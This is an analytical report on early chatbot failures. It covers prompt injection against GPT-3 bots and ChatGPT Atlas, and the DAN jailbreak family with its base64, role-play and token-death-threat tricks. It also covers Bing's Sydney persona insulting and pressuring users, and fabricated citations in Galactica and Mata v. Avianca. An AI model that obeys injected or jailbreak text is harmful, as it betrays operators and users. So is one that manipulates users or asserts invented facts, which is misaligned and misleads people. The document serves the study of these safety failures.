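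A user who gets a cake recipe from a tax-help chatbot has overridden the instructions of the firm that built it. The recipe is harmless, and OpenAI never trained the underlying model to refuse such requests. The override harms the firm, just as hijacking a bot harms its operator. The AI Incident Database's entry on remoteli.io, *GPT-3-Based Twitter Bot Hijacked Using Prompt Injection Attacks*, names Stephan de Vries as the party allegedly harmed.

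Suppose an honest customer gives a firm's tax helper an invoice in which a fraudster has hidden a line telling the helper to recommend paying tax into the fraudster's account. This indirect injection overrides the wishes of both the firm and the customer. The customer is the likely victim and may never see the hidden line. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests offers little protection, because giving out an account number is normal for a tax helper.

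Prompt injection and jailbreaking can also overlap. Greshake and colleagues put jailbreak wording in a web page to make Bing write false summaries, and some jailbreak authors borrowed phrases from prompt injection. IBM counts making ChatGPT ignore its guardrails as prompt injection, whereas OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves the term for attacks by someone other than the user or the AI. OpenAI's definition would exclude Liu's extraction of Bing's instructions, because Liu was the user.

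### Prompt injection in 2025 and 2026

Three years after Goodside's posts, nobody had found a complete fix. In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that Willison's analogy with SQL injection had become dangerous because it encouraged programmers to expect a similar fix. Programmers can make a database keep commands separate from data, but a language model does not distinguish between the two. He concluded that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be".

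David C preferred to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considered language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advised limiting what a successful attack can do. For example, an assistant that is reading email from strangers should not have access to any tool that its owner would refuse to give those strangers. He warned against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can always reword. He also feared a wave of breaches like the one that SQL injection caused before websites adopted better defences.

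Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reached a similar conclusion, comparing the problem to scams on the web and calling it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is a browser in which ChatGPT can click, type and act in the user's accounts. In one of OpenAI's tests, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but Atlas came across a planted email in the inbox and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead.

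OpenAI found that attack using a language model it had trained to propose injections, test them in a simulation that showed how the browser's model would respond, and revise them over several rounds. The attacking model also had access to the target's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. OpenAI reported that the model found strategies missing from both its human red-teaming and outside reports, but didn't say how many. Fortune (2025) reported that within days of Atlas's launch in October 2025, social media users were also sharing successful injections, including one that used a web page's buttons to tamper with the clipboard.

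Attacks have changed since remoteli.io. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) observed that the most effective ones increasingly resembled social engineering (manipulating people through deceit) more than a simple command to ignore earlier instructions. Models have also become much better at resisting direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about one in 2,000 of the direct attacks generated by OpenAI's automated attacker. It failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content, the route that Greshake and colleagues described in 2023. Even a failure rate of one in 2,000 may be enough for an attacker who can send thousands of emails at almost no cost.

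## Case reports: jailbreaks of ChatGPT and the DAN persona

When ChatGPT opened on 30 November 2022, its users faced refusals that OpenAI had trained into the model, a different obstacle from the one faced by the pranksters who had hijacked GPT-3 bots. Users found several ways around the refusals within a day. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected examples in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* because nobody else seemed to have done so yet.

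### The first week

Most methods put the forbidden request inside an innocent-looking task. Users asked for a poem or a scene in a story, or gave ChatGPT a part to act, and the information came back as verse or dialogue. Others claimed the software had a special mode for improving its filters, in which it was supposed to answer everything. Some asked for examples of bad answers and said researchers needed them to make models safer. One person used that pretext to get ChatGPT to list more ways around its safeguards. Other attempts failed, including one by a user who claimed to need the information to make a novel accurate.

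On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander pointed out that some of the disguises would never have worked on a person. ChatGPT refused to explain how to hotwire a car when users asked in plain English, but answered when they wrote the question in base64, a standard code for storing data as letters and digits. Poems, plays and codes all exposed the same category of failure, in which ChatGPT's refusal depended on how the user worded the request.

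The blogger whose tests the AI Incident Database archived retested several of the methods on 5 December, mostly with the question about hotwiring. One method, a simple instruction to switch modes, had stopped working, but a longer version of the same claim still worked. The blogger also tested a popular trick in which the user states something false about a dangerous subject so that ChatGPT will correct it. The trick failed with the hotwiring question. With uranium enrichment, ChatGPT volunteered a technical term, but anyone who already knew the term could get the same information by asking directly. Few people who posted jailbreaks checked whether a direct question would work as well, so some of the elaborate wording in circulation may have been unnecessary.

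### Where DAN came from

The best-known jailbreak appeared two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. Its author was a 22-year-old student who posted on the discussion site Reddit as walkerspider and gave The Washington Post only the name Walker (*Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN*, 2023). On a forum about ChatGPT, he had seen users share ways to make it behave like a computer terminal or discuss politics as a teenage "mean girl". He wrote a prompt that asked ChatGPT to play DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a character free of the usual rules. The prompt took him about an hour and a half of testing, according to *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023).

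Anthropic's staff had already described role-play attacks before ChatGPT launched. DAN was more convenient than hiding a question in a story, because anybody could paste in Walker's prompt and then ask whatever they liked, without writing a story to suit each question. ChatGPT often gave two answers, a normal one and one as DAN. When asked about Hitler, it first replied that it had no opinions and then, as DAN, called him "a product of his time".

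Know Your Meme's *Who or what is ChatGPT DAN* dates the breakthrough to 15 December 2022. That fits a screenshot in Kotaku's *Oh No, ChatGPT AI Has Been Jailbroken To Be More Reckless*, where DAN gives the date as 14 December, along with a time of day. Kotaku treated both as lies because ChatGPT had no access to the web. But ChatGPT's system prompt, which users had extracted earlier that month, contained the current date. The model may have copied the date and invented only the time, so the screenshot alone could easily mislead a reader about what the jailbreak had done.

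### How the search became collective

Walker's post rose to the top of the forum, and other users began trying his prompt. Within days, some found it no longer worked reliably. They changed the wording until it did, then posted the new versions as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. By February, according to The Washington Post, they had noticed that asking ChatGPT to "pretend" was no longer enough.

On 4 February 2023, a user called SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0, which added a points game. DAN started with 35 tokens (points, not the units of text that a language model processes), lost four whenever it refused a request, and would "die" when it ran out. No software kept the score, and users could not shut ChatGPT down. The threat could still work because, as The Washington Post explained, a frightened and obedient reply is a plausible response to a death threat.

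Three days later, Reddit users had posted DAN 6.0 and a shorter version called SAM, for "Simple DAN", Vice reported. Others gave the character new names, such as PACO and Based.

Nobody ran this effort, but it had some of the advantages of an organised search. The attack was just text, so a reader could copy it in seconds and try it for free. If it failed, the reader could modify it and share the new version on the forum. Willison (2022), in *A new AI game*, called ChatGPT by far the most accessible way to use a model of this kind, especially compared with the GPT-3 Playground, so far more people could join in than had experimented with GPT-3. Garbage Day's *Redditors Created A System For Threatening ChatGPT* said the forum had become "one big crowdsourced project".

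The forum also influenced which results people saw. SessionGloomy told Getahun that part of the fun was seeing how popular the post would be compared with other DAN makers' posts. Funny or shocking answers attract more votes than dull ones, and refusals attract hardly any, so the posts that reached the top of the forum, and then the newspapers, were a poor sample of what happened when people used the prompt.

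### How well DAN worked

Journalists who tried DAN in early February got mixed results. When Vice tried it, ChatGPT agreed to play the character but declined to say the worst word it knew or reveal a government secret. CNBC got a violent haiku and some other material that ChatGPT would normally withhold, but the method seemed to work only sporadically, according to Security Today's *See How Reddit Users Have Unlocked the Dark Side of ChatGPT* (2023). In Business Insider's *Reddit users have created a ChatGPT alter-ego*, reporters asked DAN 5.0 how to make crack cocaine. ChatGPT refused at first but eventually gave them information about it, as well as an answer praising Hitler's leadership. Pirate Wires' *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt* called the evidence mixed, noting that many Reddit users also complained that DAN 5.0 failed for them.

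These trials are compatible with one another, since the reporters asked different questions, possibly with different versions of the prompt, and the model's answers varied by chance. OpenAI may also have changed the model between trials. Users' screenshots don't show how often DAN worked, because anyone could ask for a fresh answer several times and post only the one that broke the rules. Measuring this would have required asking a fixed set of questions many times on a single version of the model and counting the refusals. Researchers later did this with prompts they had collected, but the posts from these first months contain no such count.

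### What OpenAI changed

Walker and other users suspected that OpenAI was blocking DAN. After his prompt had circulated for a few days, ChatGPT began to refuse some questions even in character, including questions about covid-19, and reminders to stay in character didn't help. OpenAI declined to comment on DAN, but its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had told The Washington Post in December that the company was updating the model every week in response to feedback. OpenAI could therefore have blocked the prompt deliberately within days, or an update made for some other reason could have broken it. On 7 February, three days after DAN 5.0 appeared, Vice thought that OpenAI had added more filters, though it also had no inside information.

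Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, later told MIT Technology Review that in the weeks after ChatGPT's launch her colleagues examined the worst jailbreaks the public had found and discussed how to fix each one. OpenAI added jailbreaks to its training and testing data. Some examples had spread on Twitter, and people had sent others to the company privately.

Vaibhav Kumar, a student at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed a method of hiding a forbidden request inside computer code that he asked ChatGPT to help with. He told Tech Monitor that he emailed OpenAI about his workarounds but heard nothing until his prompts had spread on Reddit and Twitter. OpenAI may have been working on the problem without telling him, but someone in his position could reasonably have concluded that publishing a jailbreak was the best way to get the company's attention.

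In the interviews, Agarwal also confirmed that the pre-launch testers had seen only problems familiar from GPT-3.5. Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, said that "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model", though "everybody" is probably an exaggeration, since many employees reportedly didn't notice the launch. Both said that the jailbreaks had not surprised OpenAI. They were speaking three months later, when the company had an incentive to say so, but the warning about harmful instructions in its launch post supports them. OpenAI probably knew that jailbreaks were possible, but neither said whether the testers had seen anything like DAN or expected jailbreaking to be so easy.

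Adding known jailbreaks to the training data could stop those prompts and some similar ones, but was unlikely to remove the weakness. Alexander compared the problem with an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had tried to train a story-writing model never to describe violence. Redwood had to find and penalise about 6,000 bad outputs to halve the failure rate. If each further halving took as much work, OpenAI could make jailbreaks rarer without ever eliminating them.

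OpenAI was publicly enthusiastic about this kind of testing. In spring 2023 its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that "democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models". He also said the company was considering a bounty programme or a network of red-teamers, according to Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*. But when OpenAI (2023) launched a programme on 11 April to pay people who reported security flaws, it excluded jailbreaks, as SC Media reported. The programme's terms list "DAN and related prompts" among the reports that earn no money and direct people to a separate form. OpenAI explains in the terms that problems with a model's safety are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". That is a fair description of jailbreaks, but excluding them meant that people who spent weeks searching for them still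 had more to gain from a popular post than from a report to OpenAI.

### Jailbreak Chat

By early 2023, jailbreaks were scattered across Reddit, Twitter and blogs, and readers couldn't easily tell which still worked. Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, created the website Jailbreak Chat to collect them. He posted prompts he had seen on forums and others he had written himself. Visitors could add their own, try those on the site, and vote them up or down based on how well they worked.

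On the *Jailbreak Chat* page of Product Hunt, a website where people announce new products, Albert described his site as a side project that had become the top online collection of its kind. He had also given each prompt an effectiveness score from 1 to 100, based on GPT-3.5, but did not explain there how he calculated it. The votes are also hard to interpret as measurements, because visitors could ask whatever they liked and might be voting on different versions of the model. A prompt with many votes may have been on the site for longer.

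Even so, gathering the prompts in one place let people try old attacks on a new model. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Albert told VentureBeat, in *Hacker demonstrates security flaws in GPT-4 just one day after launch*, that fewer than 10% of the jailbreaks he had catalogued for earlier models still worked. He gave no details of the test, so the figure is rough, but it is better evidence of progress than a few screenshots of refusals. It fits his view that OpenAI did not usually patch jailbreaks quickly, and that most stopped working when the company trained a model further or replaced it.

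The low figure also prompted Albert to look for a new jailbreak, since OpenAI had disabled most of the old prompts. Drawing on Kumar's ideas, he built one for GPT-4 in about a day, and said the hardest part was making it work for any kind of question. Soon afterwards, a visitor to his site sent him another that worked on GPT-4, which disguised the request as a translation job.

### What the jailbreaks produced

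Many of DAN's most quoted outputs were offensive because users had asked for offensive content. SessionGloomy asked for a short sentence that would violate OpenAI's guidelines, and DAN replied by endorsing violence and discrimination. The reply showed that the safeguard had failed, but it gave the user no dangerous information.

Other outputs were invented. DAN described a secret society that had created a virus to control the population, and predicted that runaway AI would arrive at 11:11 one morning in December 2045. Some versions of the prompt required DAN always to sound confident and never to admit that it couldn't do something. One later version included an instruction to make information up, according to Inverse. False answers to these prompts were partly a result of those instructions. Invented answers can still look like secrets that OpenAI was hiding, especially beside ChatGPT's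 cautious reply to the same question.

Instructions for crimes are harder to assess, because they add to the danger only if they are correct and hard to find elsewhere. Metz describes a jailbreak that got ChatGPT to explain lock-picking, which anyone can learn from books and videos. Tech Monitor obtained bomb-making instructions but called them crude, and described most jailbreaking up to then as "juvenile goading". OpenAI's experts had compared GPT-4's answers with what a search engine could provide, but a screenshot of DAN doesn't include that comparison.

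Even silly outputs could point to a serious weakness, since a prompt that could make ChatGPT swear might also get dangerous information out of a more knowledgeable model. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Vice that DAN showed that safety measures added after a model's main training were "inherently limited". Albert thought people were exaggerating the risks of GPT-4, but he wanted a public discussion before more powerful systems arrived.

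OpenAI still separates embarrassing outputs from harmful ones when it decides what to pay for. The safety bounty programme it opened in March 2026 excludes jailbreaks, such as those that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine (OpenAI, 2026). For some more serious harms, such as help with biological weapons, it invites researchers to apply to private bounty campaigns.

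## Case reports: the Sydney persona in Microsoft's Bing

Bing could produce an unruly character without a jailbreak, whereas ChatGPT users had to write a prompt like DAN to get one. Microsoft opened Bing's chat mode to a limited group on 7 February 2023, and within a week users were sharing conversations in which it argued with them and insulted them. Some had set out to provoke it, while others had only asked a simple question, such as when a film was showing. Those who tested Bing before launch might be forgiven for missing behaviour that took hours of prodding to bring out, but less easily for missing behaviour that simple questions could trigger.

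### An argument about the year

*Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023) describes the best-known case of hostility in ordinary use. A user asked when *Avatar: The Way of Water*, which had come out two months earlier, was showing in Blackpool. Bing replied that the film was due on 16 December 2022, "which is in the future", and in the same answer gave the current date as 12 February 2023. It then insisted that the year was 2022. When the user cited the calendar on their phone, Bing suggested that the phone was faulty or that the user had changed its date by accident. It accused the user of wasting its time and suggested that they apologise or start a new conversation "with a better attitude".

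Most of the model's training text was presumably older than the film, which would explain why the model originally mistook the film for a future release. The hostility is more surprising, because the user had only stated the correct date.

The evidence for this exchange is a set of screenshots that Jon Uleis posted on Twitter on 13 February. Silicon Republic warned that such conversations were hard to verify, but added that several users and news sites had reported similar replies. A GeekWire reporter had already seen Bing repeatedly make basic mistakes and deny that it was wrong. Gulf News' *Users say Microsoft's Bing chatbot gets defensive and testy* says that when the news agency AFP asked Bing about a report that the chatbot had claimed Microsoft spied on employees, Bing called the story a "smear campaign against me and Microsoft". When Pringle's magazine showed Microsoft some of the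 replies, a spokesperson did not dispute them and said the company expected mistakes during the preview.

### Hostility towards people who tested it

Other users got hostile replies after asking Bing about itself. A reporter at Tom's Hardware asked about its erratic behaviour, its bad press and the people who had "hacked" it by extracting its system prompt. Bing replied that two people in particular had harmed it and that it would like to sue several publications for slander and libel. It also said it was willing to harm its enemies, though it had no means of doing so. The reporter's questions had suggested these grievances, and Bing could search the web, so it may have found the names of its supposed enemies in news about itself.

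GBH (2023) reported that Bing also compared a technology reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. In another exchange, Bing claimed to feel "betrayed and angry" after a user questioning it turned out to be a journalist. Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*, took that example from The Washington Post. Journalists had a professional reason to look for strange behaviour and a large audience for whatever they found, so they probably account for a larger share of the published cases than of Bing's use.

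### Kevin Roose's conversation

The longest published record is a transcript by Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, who talked to Bing for more than two hours on the evening of 14 February. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) admits that he pushed the chatbot "out of its comfort zone". He published all 61 of his messages, so readers can check how far he pushed it at each point.

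Roose began with questions about Bing's rules, its abilities and what caused it stress. He then introduced the "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide. Bing summarized the idea from the web and wrote that it was "just a chat mode", though it might have a shadow self. Roose asked it to imagine what that self would feel and to be "as unfiltered as possible". In reply to this, his sixteenth message, Bing introduced a passage as an experiment that did not show "the real me", then wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive.

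Roose plainly provoked this part of the conversation, keeping to the subject even after Bing asked him to drop it. Three times Bing began to describe destructive acts or ways of hacking into systems, and each time what appeared to be a safety filter replaced the answer with a stock apology.

About an hour into the conversation, Roose wrote that he trusted and liked Bing. Bing offered to tell him a secret, and he agreed. In reply to his forty-fourth message, it wrote that it was really called Sydney and was in love with him. Roose describes the declaration as coming "out of nowhere". He had not mentioned romance, but he had spent an hour encouraging Bing to share its feelings and had asked whether they could be friends.

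It is harder to blame him for what followed. He told Bing that he was happily married, asked twice to change the subject, and then tried films and programming languages. Bing replied that he and his spouse did not love each other, and turned both topics back to love. When he asked for help with buying a rake, it gave him ordinary shopping advice, but two messages later it again said that it wanted his love.

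The transcript also shows why Bing's descriptions of itself, including its stated wish to be free, are unreliable. It claimed to be a version of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing computer code, although Microsoft later confirmed that Bing ran on GPT-4. It also invented names and funny stories for three of its developers. When Roose said he couldn't find them on the companies' websites, it replied that the developers used false names when chatting with it.

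### Microsoft's account of the first week

On 15 February, the night before Roose's column appeared, Microsoft published *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about what it had learned from testers in 169 countries. It reported that Bing could become repetitive or give answers that did not fit its "designed tone" in sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft said this happened because long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes took on the user's tone. It added that the tone problem took a lot of prompting, so most people would not encounter it.

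Microsoft also observed that people were using the chat for "social entertainment", a use it said "we didn't fully envision". If the designers expected people to ask a few questions and leave, they had little reason to test long conversations about Bing's feelings.

The post's most favourable figure was that 71% of users gave Bing's answers a thumbs up. The same GeekWire reporter, who used Bing every day, said this matched their experience and worried that news stories focused on unusual cases. But the rating covers Bing's answers in general, and a serious failure in one conversation in a hundred would hardly change it. Microsoft did not say how often conversations turned hostile.

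A Microsoft spokesperson told Prakash that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. About 1% reached 50 messages, according to a later post in the series *The new Bing & Edge* (Microsoft). If "messages" includes Bing's replies, a session of 15 questions has about 30 messages, so between 1% and 10% of conversations were long enough for the trouble Microsoft described. That is a small share, but Microsoft had promised to extend the preview to millions of people.

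### Shorter conversations and a choice of tone

On 17 February, the day after Roose's column, Microsoft limited users to five turns (one question and one answer each) per conversation and 50 per day. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing lost the earlier text. Under this limit, Roose's sixteenth message would have fallen in his fourth conversation, without the earlier talk about stress and feelings.

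Bing also began to decline questions about its feelings or about Sydney, replying that it preferred not to continue. These changes quickly reduced the problem, but they also cut off long conversations that were going well.

Within days, Microsoft loosened the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 per day, and on 24 February it raised the daily limit to 100, as Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) reported. It then raised the limit per conversation to eight, and on 8 March to ten, with 120 turns a day, according to Digital Trends (2023). Microsoft later tested 20 turns per conversation and 200 per day.

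Microsoft let users choose from three tones. "Precise" produced shorter answers closer to ordinary search results, "Creative" produced longer and more descriptive ones, and "Balanced" was in between. The company also said it had changed behaviour that made some replies "appear defensive or adversarial".

Microsoft also added tags to the single stream of text that the language model receives, to help it distinguish the user's words, text from web searches and its own earlier replies, according to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*. gHacks took the higher turn limit as a sign that the tags were working. That may be right, but Microsoft was changing several other things in the same weeks, so outsiders can't tell which changes helped.

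### Why Bing behaved this way

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he didn't know why Bing had declared its love. He thought the length and range of the conversation might have contributed. That is plausible, because in a long conversation much of the text the model continues is its own earlier replies. If those replies have become strange, another strange reply is more likely.

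Roose's transcript fits this explanation well. In the last part of the conversation, most of Bing's replies end by asking whether he believes, trusts and likes it. Its answer about programming languages has the same chains of repeated phrases as its declarations of love. Bing also seems to have lost track of who was speaking. When Roose asked which languages it knew, it began its reply by asking the same question about itself. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* describes such confusion as a cause of unsuitable replies in long sessions.

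Length doesn't explain the argument about the year, however, since that conversation turned hostile after only a few exchanges. By Pringle's account, imitation of the user's tone doesn't explain it either, because Bing became insulting while the user was still trying to establish the date. Imitation better explains the first half of Roose's conversation. He asked intimate questions and got intimate answers, and when he apologised and said this was his first time chatting like this, Bing apologised and claimed the same. Later he was sceptical and tried to calm things down, but Bing became more ardent, imitating its own tone more than his.

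A third possible cause is incomplete safety training. When Microsoft confirmed in March that Bing ran on GPT-4, Mehdi's post *Confirmed* described the model as "customized for search". This early version may have lacked some of the adjustments OpenAI made before releasing GPT-4 itself. Training on human ratings should discourage a model from insulting a user who corrects it, since few people would rate the insult above an apology. ChatGPT had already had such training and had been public for two months when Bing's chatbot launched, and its users generally needed elaborate prompts to produce similar personas.

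OpenAI warned Microsoft that it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange responses of an unreleased version of GPT-4, according to a Wall Street Journal report that TechYes summarises. The warning is some evidence that OpenAI was concerned about releasing the model too early, but it doesn't establish exactly what training the model lacked. Press accounts disagree about whether Microsoft's version had received any training on human ratings.

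The character probably came from the text on which OpenAI had trained the model. Roose suggested that the model might have drawn on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human. McGregor's *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (2023) compares the conversation to improvised theatre, where performers accept what their partner proposes and build on it. Shanahan and colleagues similarly describe chatbots as role-players. On this view, Roose proposed a machine with a repressed dark side, and the model continued the scene with familiar material.

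Training on fiction explains what Bing wrote better than why Bing wrote it so readily, because ChatGPT had also learned from a great deal of fiction. But the causes could have combined. Stories could have supplied the resentful or lovesick machine, and a long or heated conversation could have made a model with too little training against that character likely to write as it. To separate these causes, Microsoft would have had to run the same conversations many times on versions of the model with different training. It described no such experiment in its posts about the preview.

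### Earlier complaints from India

Similar behaviour had appeared months before the February launch. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user named Deepa Gupta posted a complaint about a chatbot called Sydney on Microsoft's support forum. Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, reports that the chatbot had become rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sophia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen. It also called Gupta "irrelevant and doomed". Willison (2023), in *20th February 2023*, quotes another reply in which it described itself as "perfect and superior" and beyond the user's feedback.

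Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* notes that Gupta became more aggressive as the quarrel went on and swore at the chatbot. A second complaint in the same thread looks more like ordinary use. According to Futurism, a user told the chatbot on 5 December that Elon Musk now owned Twitter. The chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal was still the chief executive and accused the user of spreading disinformation. The model had outdated information and accused the user who corrected it, as it did in the later argument about the year.

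Neither Mollman nor Futurism could confirm that the quoted replies were genuine, but a hoax would be hard to explain. The thread is dated more than two months before the February screenshots, and Gupta already knew a code name that became widely known only after users extracted Bing's instructions. Microsoft later confirmed that it had been testing a chatbot with that name in India, though it did not comment on Gupta's exchange. Ben Schmidt, an information designer who drew attention to the thread, thought Microsoft had also tried the chatbot in Indonesia, but he was not certain.

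It is less clear which model the Indian users were talking to. Microsoft said in February 2023 that the trials had begun in late 2020 with "earlier models". If the complaints were about one of those, an unfinished GPT-4 can't fully explain Sydney. But Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, reports that Microsoft had also tried GPT-4 on Bing in India. The company first denied this, then confirmed it after an investigation by The New Yorker. Gupta may therefore have been using much the same model as Roose, although the confirmation does not show which model produced the replies in the thread.

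### Could a laboratory have found it?

The day after Roose's conversation, Scott told him it was good to have such discussions in the open, because "these are things that would be impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft made a weaker claim in its post that evening, saying it could not improve the product "solely in the lab".

The stronger claim is hard to accept. Roose talked to Bing for one evening, without special equipment or the help of millions of other users, and its first alarming answer came in reply to his sixteenth message. An employee with the same access could have done this before launch. A tester could also have found the other kind of failure by correcting Bing about recent events, an obvious thing to try on a search engine whose model was trained on older text.

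A laboratory would more plausibly miss the behaviour if it tested in the usual way. Anthropic's paid attackers normally stopped after one to four turns, and a test built on short conversations and a list of forbidden topics would have had little chance of producing Roose's love scene. Bing's filter deleted some of the chatbot's answers about destructive acts but let through an hour of declarations of love, which suggests that Microsoft had prepared for recognisable kinds of harmful content but not for a chatbot that would pester its user. Public use helped by showing what people would do with the product. One tester would have been enough to try a long personal conversation once somebody had thought of it.

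The complaints from India support Microsoft's weaker claim, since they came from people using the product, not from a laboratory. But they also show that the February launch wasn't necessary to find the problem. A much less publicised trial had already brought out the insults and the refusal to accept a correction, although the known complaints include no declarations of love.

Microsoft appears not to have acted on the complaints. Gupta triggered the behaviour, recognised that something was wrong and reported it to Microsoft in writing. Matsakis (2023) recounts in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* that a customer service representative replied that she wasn't sure she understood the post and asked whether it was about Bing. Another user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. Yet in February Mikhail Parakhin, who ran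 Microsoft's advertising and web services, said Sydney had run in several markets for a year and had drawn "literally zero negative feedback" of this kind. He later conceded that the team's analysis seemed to have overlooked some complaints.

If Parakhin was describing what his team knew, the warning had reached Microsoft but not the people who could act on it. Matsakis thought executives could be forgiven for missing a few forum posts, but not for forgetting that chatbots tend to go wrong when provoked. A handful of complaints would have been hard to notice in a year's worth of feedback, and nobody has published how many similar ones Microsoft received. But someone who understood the product could have read Gupta's post and spent an hour trying to reproduce the problem.

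OpenAI's reported warning suggests that the failure to act went beyond the support forum. Madhyamam, summarising The New Yorker's investigation, reports that OpenAI advised against the GPT-4 trial in India and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft has written that the companies set up the board's processes in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release, and that GPT-4 went through such a review. Both accounts could be true if the board reviewed GPT-4 after the trial, when members of the public in India had already used it.

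## Case reports: invented facts, emotional attachment and other failures

The user who argued with Bing about the year only wanted to see a film. Other people also ran into failures without trying to defeat a safeguard, often while using a chatbot for the kind of work its developer advertised.

### Invented facts

Two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts. According to Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*, Meta launched it on 15 November 2022 and promoted it as a tool for summarising research and solving equations. Scientists were sharing its mistakes within hours, according to a press report archived in the AI Incident Database. Michael Black, director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, wrote that its answers were wrong or biased but "sounded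 right and authoritative". Vice reported that some answers credited real researchers with papers that did not exist. Willie Agnew, a computer scientist, noticed that searches for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, probably because of an automatic filter.

Meta paused the demonstration on 17 November and thanked users for their feedback in a statement quoted in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022). Meta already knew that the model was unreliable. Its paper *Galactica* (2022) had reported that the model scored 26% on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether a model's answers are true. The paper called this performance low, although two other large models had scored 21% and 19%. It also said that language models needed some way of verifying their output before anyone relied on them in real products.

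Ross Taylor, who led the project, later explained the launch in a comment that Willison quotes. The demonstration carried four warnings about hallucination, the field's word for invented facts. His team of eight had foreseen the criticism but was overworked and released the model "without checks". They also wanted to learn what scientific questions people would ask, which is a good reason for a public trial. Taylor complained that journalists had asked about subjects outside the model's domain, but Black was a scientist asking for scientific text, so this doesn't explain his results. Meta therefore learned little about what kind of errors to expect, although it did learn that experts would find them almost immediately and would not be satisfied by four warnings.

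Gizmodo pointed out that false citations could hurt the reputations of the scientists named in them. ChatGPT soon produced more damaging claims about real people. In April 2023, The Washington Post reported that Eugene Volokh, a law professor, had asked ChatGPT for examples of harassment at law schools. Its response accused Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, of sexually harassing a student and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Reuters reported the same week that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, might sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose.

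Hood could recognise the claim as false, but he learned of it from members of the public rather than by asking the chatbot about himself. Other people may never hear what a chatbot has told strangers about them, so the number of complaints is a poor guide to the number of false accusations.

The most thoroughly documented case of invented facts comes from a New York court. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had struck his knee. His lawyers filed a brief citing earlier court decisions, but Avianca's lawyers and the judge, P. Kevin Castel, could not find some of them. Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to provide copies. They supplied texts for all but one, after ChatGPT had told them that the cases "indeed exist", according to Wikipedia's article *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who had used ChatGPT, testified on 8 June 2023 that he had thought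 it "was a search engine", Inner City Press (2023) reported.

In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, Castel (2023) imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm and ordered them to write to every judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of an opinion. There were six such opinions, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. Castel punished the lawyers mainly for standing by the fake cases after others had questioned them. The law firm Steptoe notes in its summary that he would not have sanctioned them if they had admitted the mistake immediately.

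OpenAI had disclosed this weakness when it launched ChatGPT and had called it "challenging" to fix, as VentureBeat recalled. It had also measured InstructGPT's tendency to make things up, and the GPT-4 card warned about both false statements and users' overreliance on them. But the consequence was new, and Castel called the situation an "unprecedented circumstance", according to Hinshaw's *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT* (2023). The case also shows how much detection depended on the setting. Avianca's lawyers had a professional reason to look up every citation and access to the necessary databases, while a student who asks ChatGPT for help with an essay usually has nobody checking the references so closely.

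### Emotional attachment

Sydney declared its love to a journalist who knew he was testing software, but companion chatbots, which companies sell as friends or romantic partners, reached people who were looking for a relationship. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the developer of one such app, Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. The developer restricted sexual role-play in the app that month. On Reddit, users described the change as the loss of a partner, and moderators posted links to suicide-prevention services. The distress came from a change to the product, so testing the chatbot's answers before the change could not have detected it.

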